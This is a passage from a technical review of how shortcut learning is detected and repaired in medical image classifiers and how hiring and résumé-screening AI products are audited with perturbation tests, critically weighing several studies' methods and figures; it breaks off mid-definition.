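ShorT does not show whether a model uses age because older patients are more often ill, or because the disease and ageing change the image in similar ways. Sharma tries to tell these apart by erasing age and sex from a frozen representation, refitting a simple disease classifier, and measuring the loss of AUC. Sharma then pairs each sick patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age, and repeats the erasure on the pairs. Within the pairs, age no longer predicts the diagnosis, so any remaining loss suggests that erasing age also erased signs of disease. Sharma subtracts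 the loss caused by erasing ages and sexes that have been shuffled between patients, to allow for the damage that any erasure does.

On the same X-ray collection that Brown and colleagues used, erasure lowered AUC for effusion by 0.013 to 0.022, and matching on age removed about 95% of that loss. This agrees with the ShorT finding that classifiers trained on these data use age as a shortcut. For cardiomegaly, a small loss remained after matching on age and disappeared only when Sharma also matched on sex, so someone auditing age alone would have mistaken reliance on sex for shared biology.

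The method can easily miss real overlap. When Sharma altered the representations of patients with glaucoma to make them look older, erasure lowered AUC by 0.125 on all patients but by only 0.007 on matched pairs, barely above the test's resolution of 0.005. The refitted classifier had recovered most of the erased signal from related features. Sharma also uses "shortcut" broadly, to cover any benefit from the association between age and diagnosis in the data, even if older people everywhere are more likely to have the disease. Whether to remove such an association still depends on where and how the classifier will be used.

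### Separating features or rebalancing the data

Another approach to repair lets the network keep the shortcut feature but stores it apart from the disease, which researchers call feature disentanglement. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several such methods with rebalancing. Their networks reduce each image to four numbers, two for the disease ($z_1$) and two for the shortcut feature ($z_2$). Training minimises

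$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2),$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the average penalty for wrong predictions of the disease and the shortcut feature, and $D$ measures how strongly the two pairs of numbers depend on each other. One choice for $D$ is distance correlation, which is zero only if they are independent. Another is mutual information, which a further network has to estimate during training.

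The researchers used two medical tasks. In chest X-rays, the disease was effusion and the shortcut feature was the patient's sex. In retinal scans, the disease was drusen (deposits under the retina) and the shortcut was a filter they had applied to the images. The label and shortcut agreed in 95% of training images but only 5% of test images. The table shows AUC on the test images, and how often a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from $z_1$ (50% is chance).

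| Method | AUC, effusion | AUC, drusen | Sex read from $z_1$ | Training time, effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 min |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 min |
| Gradient reversal | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 min |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 min |

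Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with disentanglement works better than rebalancing alone. For effusion the two were practically tied, with scores of 0.84 and 0.85 and a variation of about 0.05 between training runs. The combination had a clearer advantage for drusen, where its results were also much more consistent. But the shortcut in the drusen images was a filter that the researchers had added, and it looks the same in every image. For the one natural shortcut in the benchmark, oversampling the rare groups produced nearly all of the improvement, and distance correlation without oversampling barely helped.

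The benchmark probably makes the unrepaired classifier look worse than one in ordinary use, because even the unrepaired network was trained to predict the patient's sex as well as the disease (a positive $\gamma$ in ShorT's terms). A classifier trained only on effusion would be less likely to store information about sex in the layers that the two tasks share in the benchmark.

Disentanglement removed more of the shortcut than rebalancing did from the part of the representation meant for the disease. Müller and Berens consider this a difference in quality that AUC doesn't measure. It may matter if someone later trains a new classifier on the representation, but it doesn't show that the rebalanced network relied more on sex. Like rebalancing, their disentanglement methods need a record of the shortcut feature for every training image, and they tested only one known feature at a time.

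If retraining the extractor is impractical, a developer can correct the scores instead. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, start from the fact that a classifier normally learns how common the disease is in each group. Suppose that in training, 75% of films with a chest drain and 25% of films without one show a collapsed lung. A film with no informative signs then scores 0.75 if it has a drain and 0.25 if it doesn't. To convert a score $r$ from a group with disease rate $\pi_g$ to a common rate $\pi^*$, one multiplies the odds of the score by the odds of the common rate and divides by the odds of the group's own rate:

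$$\frac{r'}{1 - r'} = \frac{r}{1 - r} \times \frac{\pi^* / (1 - \pi^*)}{\pi_g / (1 - \pi_g)}.$$

With $\pi^* = 0.5$, both uninformative films get a score of 0.5. In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a separate correction for each group on validation films, weighted so that the disease is equally common in both groups.

On films where the drain was misleading, the correction raised AUC from 0.23 to 0.73. This test compared patients who had a collapsed lung and no drain with patients who had a drain and no collapsed lung. On films where the drain pointed to the right answer, AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73, because the classifier could no longer benefit from the drain. Last-layer retraining did less well, with a combined score of 0.56 across the two kinds of film, compared with 0.73 for the correction. The original network had evidently learned signs of the disease as well as the drain. However,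 the test set had only 100 films, and another network had supplied most of the drain records.

The correction requires someone to record whether each new patient has a drain, but it offers a way to keep a real risk factor. The formula works equally well with a different target rate for each group, so a hospital that knows how common the disease is among its older and younger patients could use those rates instead of a single one. These rates are hard to learn because they can be estimated from unlabelled films only under further assumptions.

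A repair that works at one hospital may fail at another. For 16 combinations of disease and demographic attribute, Yang and colleagues measured how models' fairness on data like their training set correlated with their fairness at other hospitals. The correlation was weakly positive in three combinations and negative in five, where models that were fairer on data like their training set tended to be less fair elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals, which is a reason to prefer weaker encoding when two models are otherwise equal.

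### Who can use this design

ShorT is a test for developers because it requires the training data, a task label and a recorded attribute for every case, and enough computing power to train a large network over a hundred times. A regulator could ask a company to run it, but an outsider can't apply it to a deployed product.

Even for a developer, the result applies to a training procedure rather than a particular model. If the 125 networks show a shortcut, the finished classifier probably has it too, but the test doesn't measure how many of its errors the shortcut causes. The developer also needs to check that changing $\gamma$ produced a wide range of encoding. In the digit experiment, networks trained with different random seeds sometimes varied greatly in how strongly they encoded the colour, which can hide the effect of the intervention.

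The test is also limited by its fairness measure, separation, which assumes that error rates rise or fall steadily with age. A classifier that fails equally often for the very young and the very old could therefore score close to zero. Any such measure is noisy when groups are small. The test also covers only the attribute the developer names, so a network that no longer benefits from age may still rely on a drain, a scanner or a hospital marker that nobody recorded.

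## Examining finished medical image models: masking, attribution maps and internal features

Shortcut testing requires retraining a classifier 125 times, which an auditor who receives a finished classifier can't do. The auditor can instead change the classifier's input images, calculate which parts of an image affect its output, or examine its internal features. These methods don't change the classifier, although some need additional networks for comparison.

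### The COVID-19 audit

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported networks that detected COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks in the same way and examined what those networks had learned. The COVID-positive X-rays came from a collection of 408 images gathered from scientific papers and websites. The negative X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health collection of 112,120 images from a single American hospital.

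Every positive film came from one source and every negative film from the other, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. The data therefore can't be balanced jointly by source and label. Training a network to discard source information doesn't work either, because it would also have to discard the information that distinguishes the diagnoses.

The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues expected these X-rays to contain fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative ones came from the same region. Yet networks trained on them also did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources and badly on the original dataset. The negative Spanish X-rays came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

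Other explanations for the drop had little support, as simpler models showed the same gap. Scientific papers may favour X-rays with visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, but the gap remained when the only X-rays counted as positive were those on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

To find out what the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues calculated saliency maps, which score each pixel by its influence on the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm, arrows drawn on published films, and laterality markers (letters that label the left or right side of the body).

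They then trained a generative network to turn negative films into convincing positive ones and the reverse. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and changed the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered films to the new class, so the alterations included most of what they used. Because the generator made all these changes at once, the test couldn't show which ones mattered.

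In one edit, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative film. The log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive film and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. The rise multiplied the negative film's odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative film's score by more. In another edit, moving the shoulders of a negative film to the top corners, where they usually appear in positive films, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from individual films, so they show that the features can have a large effect but not how many patients they would affect.

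An external test can expose a classifier's reliance on laterality markers, because another hospital's markers look different. It can miss shortcuts that also work at the new hospital. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals almost as well as at the original ones, and patients' positions differed between positive and negative films in both datasets. If hospitals everywhere tend to X-ray their sickest patients from the front, a classifier can rely on beam direction and still pass an external test.

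DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the half that remained on another hospital's films came from shortcuts. Some of the half that was lost may also have come from real signs that look different on those films.

### Hiding the diseased region

The marker swap required someone to suspect the marker, but a cruder edit can detect shortcuts that nobody has named. The auditor hides the part of the image where the disease is and checks whether the classifier still detects it. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mask of Truth* with 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, the collection that supplied the negative Spanish films for the COVID-19 audit. The test needs no annotations of the shortcut feature, but it does need diagnoses to calculate accuracy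 and an outline of the lungs on every film, which another network had already drawn.

They trained separate networks on five versions of the films: complete, with the lungs blacked out, with a rectangle containing the lungs blacked out, with only the lungs visible, and with only the rectangle visible. The rectangle is a useful check because blacking out only the lungs leaves their shape in the image.

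Hiding the lungs reduced performance surprisingly little. Networks trained and tested on the same version of the images reached AUCs between 0.85 and 0.93 for pleural effusion, including on the version without the rectangle. Without the rectangle, the lowest AUC across five diagnoses was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view reached 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for effusion, so the film outside the rectangle contained more diagnostic information than those three facts.

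This shows that a network *can* diagnose from the surroundings if it has nothing else. To test whether an ordinary network does so, Sourget and colleagues gave masked films to the networks trained on complete ones. For all five diagnoses, these networks did better on films with the lungs removed than on films showing only the lungs. With only the exact lung area visible, they were near or below chance for three diagnoses.

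Part of that failure may come from the mask itself, since lungs cut out against a black background look unlike anything in the training data. Some of the area around the lungs is also medically relevant. An enlarged heart should still be detectable when only the lungs are hidden, because the heart remains visible, and fluid can collect just outside the lung outline.

Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident to diagnose 75 films to see how much legitimate evidence remained after masking. The images with hidden lungs included 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart. This result makes it unlikely that the networks relied mainly on signs a radiologist would use, but it comes from one reader, who also found some complete films difficult without knowing the X-ray view.

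Masking gave no such warning for glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. Sourget and colleagues used Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 retinal photographs. Doctors look for glaucoma by comparing the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the hollow at its centre, called the cup. A network trained and tested on the disc alone reached an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for complete photographs. The AUC was 0.58 with the disc hidden and 0.44 with a rectangle around the disc hidden. An auditor would probably have concluded that the classifier used the right part of the eye.

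It may still have used the wrong property of that part. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, but when Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma photographs only, the disc-only network's AUC rose to 1.0. It had evidently learned to associate a larger disc with glaucoma. A heat map wouldn't reveal this, because it would highlight the disc whether the network used the disc's size or the cup inside it. However, the test enlarged the hole in a black mask, which complete photographs don't have, so it gives reason to suspect that the ordinary network uses disc size but doesn't show that it does.

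Training only on the relevant region did not repair the networks. When tested on complete X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, networks trained on the exact lung region reached AUCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for networks trained on complete X-rays. The comparison is unfair to the lung-only networks, which were not trained on complete X-rays.

### OSCAR: comparing heat maps across a dataset

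Masking works when the shortcut lies outside the diseased region. A patient's sex, however, affects much of a chest X-ray, and a person looking at heat maps one by one may not recognise its effect. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces OSCAR, a method that combines the maps from a whole dataset and compares them with those of two reference networks.

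OSCAR uses two reference networks trained on the same data, which is balanced by sex. One performs the same task as the audited network, and the other predicts sex. Each network produces a heat map for every test image. OSCAR divides the image into regions, ranks them by their average importance, and takes each region's median rank over all images.

Two networks may rank regions similarly simply because both respond to prominent parts of the body. OSCAR therefore uses the balanced network's ranks to predict those of the other two networks, by linear regression, and keeps only the prediction errors. If $e_T$ and $e_S$ are the errors for the audited network and the sex network in each region $r$, the partial correlation is

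$$\rho = \frac{\sum_r e_{T,r}\, e_{S,r}}{\sqrt{\sum_r e_{T,r}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_r e_{S,r}^2}}.$$

An invented example with five regions shows the calculation. Rank 1 is the most important region.

| Region | Balanced | Audited | Sex | $e_T$ | $e_S$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower lung | 1 | 2 | 4 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Upper lung | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Heart | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1.0 | −1 | −1.0 |
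| Breast shadow | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2.4 | −2 | 4.8 |
| Corner | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.2 | 2 | 2.4 |

The products add up to 6.0 and the partial correlation is 0.65. Most of the correlation comes from the breast shadow, which the audited and sex networks both rank higher than the balanced network's ranks would predict. The corner is the least important region for all three networks, but it also contributes because the audited and sex networks rank it even lower than predicted. A region can therefore have a high contribution even if the audited network doesn't use it.

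Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on CheXpert, a Stanford collection of chest X-rays. They trained effusion classifiers on 10,000 X-rays in which sex and effusion were almost perfectly linked, with only 50 breaking the pattern. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network type and how they divided the image. For Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans, it was 0.89.

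As the share of films that broke the pattern rose to 40%, the partial correlation on the X-rays also dropped towards zero, as it should. Sex remained almost as easy to read from the representation of ResNet-50, one of the two networks (AUC 0.924 before and 0.909 with fully balanced data). This is another case where the fact that a network encodes a feature is poor evidence that it relies on it.

Even a high partial correlation shows only that two networks depend on the same regions of an image. They may use different features there, since effusion and breast tissue can overlap on a film. Changing the network's internal signals gives more direct evidence. Achara and colleagues reduced the weight of regions aligned with the sex network and adjusted the weight of those aligned with the balanced one. They also applied the same weights in the wrong places. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

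| Task and network | No change | OSCAR weights | Misplaced weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Blond hair, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Effusion, ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Effusion, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

For faces, this is good evidence that the map located something the network relied on. The evidence is weak for X-rays, perhaps because information about sex is spread over the whole chest. Also, the search that set the strength of the weights used labelled test cases.

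OSCAR needs diagnoses and patients' sex for the data used to train its two reference networks, though nobody has to mark the shortcut on the image. The images must also be aligned so that the same region covers the same anatomy in each. An outside auditor with only a few unlabelled films could not run it.

### Several patterns within one dataset

A median over all images can hide a shortcut that matters in only some of them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the partial correlation separately for each image and keeps the regions with positive contributions as a "shortcut map". Swapping the roles of the two reference networks gives a "task map", which shows where the audited network agrees with the balanced one.

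The next step is to join the two maps for each image and look for recurring patterns. This is done mainly with non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each image as a mixture of a few patterns, eight in most experiments. All the patterns concern one recorded attribute, such as sex or hospital. The method can show that sex matters in different places on different films, but it can't reveal that the network also relies on which scanner was used if that wasn't recorded.

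In one pattern found in celebrity photographs, the network misclassified nine of the ten most typical images. Nine of the ten showed men, and eight showed blond people. Achara and colleagues chose to display the patterns with the highest error rates, so this example is weak evidence of the method's general value. In a fairer test, they learned the patterns and their error rates from half of the test images and used them to rank the other half by risk of error. Across five datasets, the 20% of images ranked riskiest contained well over 20% of the errors. This ranking could help an auditor decide which images to inspect, but estimating the error rates requires correctly labelled images.

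Masking tests supported the task maps more clearly than the shortcut maps. For effusion, hiding the eighth of the image that mattered most to the task lowered a vision transformer's accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, while hiding random regions lowered it by 6.5. Hiding the shortcut regions raised accuracy by 1.1 points. With ResNet-50, hiding shortcut regions narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups by 5.9 points, almost the same as the 5.7 points from hiding random regions.

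Achara and colleagues also used the maps to weaken shortcut regions and strengthen task regions inside the networks. After this first round, they ran four more, each time calculating new maps and using them only to weaken shortcut regions. The table shows the vision transformer's accuracy gap between the best and worst groups, in percentage points, alongside the gap for a network trained on balanced data.

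| Task and attribute | No change | One round | Five rounds | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, gender | 23.7 | 19.7 | 13.9 | 7 |
| Effusion, sex | 36.9 | 24.1 | 16.6 | 10 |
| Type of bird, background | 41.6 | 31.9 | 23.9 | 6 |
| Tumour tissue, hospital | 31.6 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 11 |
| Melanoma, source of image | 38.2 | 30.8 | 31.7 | 14 |

The gap shrank in every row, though on effusion one round barely changed it for ResNet-50 (from 41.4 to 41.3 points). Anyone who can draw these maps has already trained a balanced network, which has the smallest gap in every row (last column), so they could use that network instead of repairing the original. The maps are more useful for explaining what is wrong with the original.

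### An attention head that responds to printed text

Heat maps summarise what a whole network does with an image. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for a single component that implements a shortcut. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, 196 in this case, and uses attention heads to combine information from them. Each head gives every patch a weight that determines how much the patch contributes to the network's summary of the image.

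Muhumuza and Kalenzi examined all 144 attention heads of a transformer trained on ordinary photographs. On an X-ray with text printed in the corner, one head put 34.6% of its weight on a single patch of that text, while no other head put more than 12.4% on any one patch. They called the head's behaviour "spurious" if its average weight in the top left corner was more than twice that in the centre. This was true of 123 of 200 COVID-19 X-rays (62%) and 79% of 200 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health. Two other transformers had similar heads.

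To test whether the head was responding to the text in the corner, researchers replaced the corner with a realistic continuation of the surrounding image. The weight on the corner fell in 158 of the 200 films. The weight on the lungs rose by half on average in the films that met the criterion and hardly changed in the others. This is reasonable evidence that the head responds to something in the corner, most likely the contrast of printed letters.

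The head's response to text isn't evidence of a diagnostic shortcut. The transformer had been trained on ordinary photographs and made no diagnoses, so the head can't have learned to associate certain text with disease. Muhumuza and Kalenzi found that this response persisted when they trained the network further on 200 X-rays, but that doesn't show that the diagnosis depends on it.

To test that dependence, they switched off the corresponding head in a chest X-ray classifier whose training had started from this type of transformer. If the classifier relied on printed text through this head, switching it off should change predictions more often for films with the corner pattern than for other films.

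| Heads switched off | Predictions changed, corner pattern | Predictions changed, other films | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corner head | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| The corner head and two others | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

Neither comparison found a difference. In another classifier, switching off the corner head changed only one prediction in 200 (p = 0.435). Muhumuza and Kalenzi's explanation is that many components carry the information about the text, so the network can do without these three. They conclude that the three heads belong to an annotation-reading circuit that tests of a model's output cannot detect.

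The results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the classifiers don't use the text. The increase from 5% to about 10% doesn't favour redundancy, because removing more parts of a network will usually disturb more predictions. It is also doubtful that the two additional heads carry the text. They were unusually focused, but neither put more than 9.4% of its weight on any patch, and Muhumuza and Kalenzi don't show that these heads respond to corners. Muhumuza and Kalenzi also don't show that the corner head still responded to text in the classifiers where they switched it off.

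The samples are also small. Turning off the corner head changed the result for about six films with the corner pattern and four without it, so the comparison could have missed a real difference of several percentage points.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi had 200 films with the corner realistically filled in, so they could have tested directly whether the classifiers' diagnoses changed on them. If the diagnoses changed but switching off the heads had no specific effect, the information would probably be spread over other components. If the diagnoses stayed the same, there would be little reason to think the text mattered. DeGrave and colleagues used this kind of output test to detect reliance on laterality markers. The claim that such tests can't find the problem is therefore unsupported.

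### Features judged by an AI agent

In SHIFT, a person decided which features of a sparse autoencoder were irrelevant to the task. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, decide instead. Their example was collapsed lung, with the chest drain as the shortcut feature. They trained a final layer on top of an existing X-ray model, which they left unchanged, using 1,152 films from CheXpert. Half the films showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and the other half showed neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly.

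The sparse autoencoder decomposed this model's representation into 12,288 features. Fel and colleagues kept the 120 that best separated films with and without a collapsed lung, and asked the language model to rate how spurious each was from 0 to 10. Twenty-four features scored at least 8 when the instructions were about tubes and drains, and 38 did when they were about any cue that isn't evidence of a collapsed lung. The 38 included features for heart monitor leads, printed text and the borders of the image.

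The next step turned the selected features into directions in the original representation. Within each diagnosis, Fel and colleagues compared films where the features were strong with films where they were weak. The average difference gave a direction $v$, and they added up to seven more directions to capture drains in different positions. They then refitted the final layer with a penalty on its use of these directions. For a final layer with weights $w$ and a single direction, the simplest penalty gives

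$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(w \cdot v)^2,$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the addition. The representation still encodes the drain, but the final layer has a reason not to use it.

Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% for ordinary training on the confounded films and 56.0% for training on balanced ones. Several versions that used the language model's choices matched or exceeded the balanced result. Each group had only 25 test patients, so each patient accounts for four percentage points, and small advantages over balanced training are weak evidence of improvement. Even 56% is poor for a diagnosis with two possible answers, since random guessing would average 50%.

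The procedure also relied on drain records more than the word "autonomous" suggests. The language model never saw them, but the 600 films used to derive the directions were balanced by drain and diagnosis, which requires those records. In the confounded films, every patient with a collapsed lung has a drain and no other patient does, so comparing those films within each diagnosis would not have separated films with drains from films without. Fel and colleagues also chose the penalty's strength and the number of directions by worst-group accuracy on 100 patients whose drain status was recorded. Another network had produced the records, so a hospital could perhaps obtain them with little effort. The experiment still doesn't show that the method can repair a classifier when nobody knows which patients have drains.

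### How far detectors agree

An auditor who applies several detectors to the same data may get conflicting answers. *ShortKit-ML* is a software package whose developers compared 13 detectors, and their results give an idea of how often this happens. The detectors take a network's representations, the task labels and each patient's recorded sex, age or race. Some try to predict the attribute from the representation, some look for clusters, and others compare predictions between groups.

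On CheXpert, with representations from seven networks, six to eight of the 13 detectors flagged sex, and six or seven flagged age and race. On MIMIC-CXR, another chest X-ray dataset, five or six flagged sex and five flagged age and race. Roughly half of the detectors flagged each attribute, which looks like moderate agreement.

Many of the detectors' alarms are spurious. The developers also ran the detectors on artificial data in which the attribute had no effect, and three of them raised an alarm every time. Of the other ten, only two to five flagged any attribute in the X-ray data. A fourth detector, which analyses the frequency content of the representation, always gave false alarms once the representation had 512 numbers. RAD-DINO, one of the tested X-ray models, produces 768. If that detector is also excluded, only one clustering method flags age or race in RAD-DINO's representation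 of the MIMIC-CXR films.

Four of the 12 detectors that the developers tried on artificial data never raised an alarm, however strong the planted effect, because they depend on training behaviour or predictions that the artificial data lacked. Another three always raised one, so only the remaining five could change how many detectors raised an alarm.

A threshold of at least seven alarms out of 12 removed the false positives and still detected medium and strong effects, but it missed weak ones. It also transfers poorly to real films, since no attribute reached seven alarms on the full MIMIC-CXR data.

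Simple classifiers could predict sex from most of the X-ray representations but never flagged race, while the clustering method flagged both. The developers suggest that information about sex is easy to read with a linear rule, while information about race is more diffuse. If so, an audit that used only linear classifiers would miss race. Many detectors gave false alarms, so the clustering result needs confirmation before an auditor accepts that explanation.

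Most detectors measure what the representation encodes, so agreement between them cannot show whether a diagnosis depends on the attribute. *ShortKit-ML* treats an alarm as a reason to investigate further. Before counting alarms, an auditor can shuffle the recorded attribute among patients with the same diagnosis and run every detector again. Any detector that still raises an alarm is responding to something other than the attribute.

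## Perturbation tests of hiring systems

An employer never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job. An outside auditor of a hiring product knows even less, and usually can't see the model or its training data. But the auditor can buy access to the product and run a perturbation test, which means submitting an application, changing something in it that has no bearing on the job, and submitting it again.

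### Testing without the right answer

Suppose the auditor submits the same résumé as a PDF and then as a Word document. Nobody knows whether the applicant would be a good hire, but the answer is the same for both files, so if the scores differ, the product relies on file format. This test works like counterfactual edits to X-rays, but the edit is much easier to make because saving a résumé in another format doesn't change its words.

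For yes-or-no decisions, the test also gives a minimum error rate. If a share $d$ of applicants get different decisions on their two files, one of the two decisions must be wrong for each of those applicants. The error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the two formats therefore satisfy

$$e_1 + e_2 \geq d.$$

If the format changes the decision for 20% of applicants, the average error rate across the two formats is at least 10%, though the auditor can't tell which decisions are wrong.

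Some products give the same file different scores at different times. The auditor therefore also has to submit identical files twice to measure this variation. Only a larger change in score is evidence that the product relies on the altered feature.

A product that gave every applicant seven out of ten would pass every test of this kind. Psychometrics, the study of psychological tests, distinguishes reliability (whether a test gives consistent results) from validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to). Reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. In the standard model of measurement error, if two equally good versions of a test correlate at $r$, neither can correlate with job performance at more than $\sqrt{r}$. A correlation of 0.25 between versions limits each version's correlation with performance to 0.5.

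An auditor can also change something that *should* affect the score. The journalist Hilke Schellmann found that automated phone-interview software gave scores for English competency even when the candidate spoke only German or Chinese (recounted in Rhea, Markey and colleagues, *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, 2022).

### Humantic AI and Crystal

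In *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (2022), Rhea and colleagues tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two commercial products that infer an applicant's personality from a résumé or LinkedIn profile. Both score people on the four traits of the DiSC personality test (dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness). Humantic AI also scores the "Big Five" traits, which psychologists have studied far more. Employers can use either product to rank candidates, although the DiSC website says its scores are "not recommended for pre-employment screening".

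The audit tested assumptions built into the products, for example that an employer can compare a candidate scored from a résumé with one scored from LinkedIn. It did not test whether personality predicts job performance. The researchers recruited 94 people, of whom 89 supplied résumés and 92 supplied LinkedIn profiles, and spent about $3,000 on subscriptions between November 2020 and September 2021. A week into the audit, Humantic AI noticed it and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined so that the audit would stay independent.

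Their main measure was the rank correlation between people's scores on two versions of the input. They required at least 0.90 for every trait, which a standard psychometrics textbook calls the "bare minimum" for decisions about individuals. As a rough guide, if scores follow a normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.90 means about 14% of people who score above the median on one version fall below it on the other. The figure is about 19% at a correlation of 0.82 and 50% for unrelated scores.

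A correlation can't detect a change that raises everyone's score by the same amount. To detect such a shift, the researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences between each person's two scores centre on zero. Nine traits and eleven comparisons gave 99 tests for Humantic AI, so at the usual 5% level about five would be false positives. The researchers therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests to give a threshold of about 0.0005, and the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The latter sorts the p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $0.05k/99$, and counts the $k$ smallest as significant.

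The table gives the lowest and highest correlation across traits, with the number of people in brackets.

| Comparison | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| PDF and another file format | 0.82 to 0.92 (89) | 0.98 to 1.00 (89) |
| Résumé with and without a LinkedIn link | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 (86) |
| Résumé and LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 (86) | 0.09 to 0.39 (84) |
| Same résumé, submitted twice in a row | 1.00 (89) | 1.00 (89) |
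| Same résumé, 31 days later | 1.00 (89) | 0.96 to 1.00 (89) |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 (89) | 0.22 to 0.77 (88) |

The other file format was plain text for Crystal and Word for Humantic AI. Crystal fell below the threshold on dominance and influence. This is the audit's most quoted finding, but a software update could also explain it. The researchers scored the PDFs between November 2020 and mid-January 2021 and the plain text at the end of March. They rule out an update because Crystal gave identical scores to the same text a month later, but that repeat covers only April and would not detect an update in February. Submitting both versions on the same day would have separated the effect of file format from that of an update.

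The evidence on LinkedIn links is stronger. Adding a link at the top of a résumé raised Humantic AI's median score for extraversion from 4.14 to 6.38 out of 10 and lowered dominance from 6.90 to 5.65. Both changes were significant under the stricter correction. Rhea and colleagues write that about four months separated the two versions, but the dates in their appendix are two to three weeks apart. Since scores for unchanged résumés correlated at 0.96 or more over a month, the delay can't explain correlations as low as 0.08 between scores with and without the link.

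Further experiments suggested that when Humantic AI received a résumé with a LinkedIn link, it took its information from the LinkedIn profile and ignored the résumé. The link therefore changed which document the product scored, rather than being a weak cue that the model overweighted. The product also stored the connection between the profile and any email address in the document, and a page containing only that address then got the same score as the original. One participant had listed contact details for referees, and the product linked a referee's address to the participant's profile.

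Both products let an employer rank a candidate scored from a résumé against one scored from a LinkedIn profile. A vendor could reasonably argue that the scores ought to differ because the two sources contain different information, but then an employer shouldn't compare them. The same argument can't justify score differences caused by file format, because the résumé's content is the same in each format.

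For Crystal, the researchers report no significant shift in scores between any two versions, but their table lists a p-value of 0.0012 for influence between résumés and LinkedIn profiles, below the corrected threshold of 0.0025. The median influence score was 10 out of 100 in every run, so any shift was probably small.

All these figures describe the products as they were in 2020 and 2021. Vendors can update their models without notice, so an employer considering either product should rerun the test. The researchers have published the code for it.

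### Résumé pairs with a known answer

Stability tests can't show whether a product selects better applicants. Comparing its choices with past hiring decisions can't either, because recruiters make mistakes and have biases. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by constructing résumés so that they know the right answer in advance.

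The researchers collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories from the recruitment platform Greenhouse. For each one, a large language model listed the required and preferred qualifications and wrote a basic résumé with exactly the required ones. Removing $k$ required qualifications gives a weaker candidate, and adding $k$ preferred ones gives a stronger candidate. An employer should prefer a candidate who has all of another's qualifications and at least one more, however it weighs them. To create equally qualified pairs, the language model reworded the basic résumé without changing its qualifications. The researchers then gave the two versions different signals of race and sex, using either names or awards from associations for, say, Black or women professionals.

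The model under test chooses the better candidate or abstains. Write $P(c, c')$ for its answer, with $\bot$ for abstention. Over a set $S$ of unequal pairs, each with a stronger candidate $c^+$ and a weaker candidate $c^-$, *criterion validity* is the share of pairs in which it picks the stronger one:

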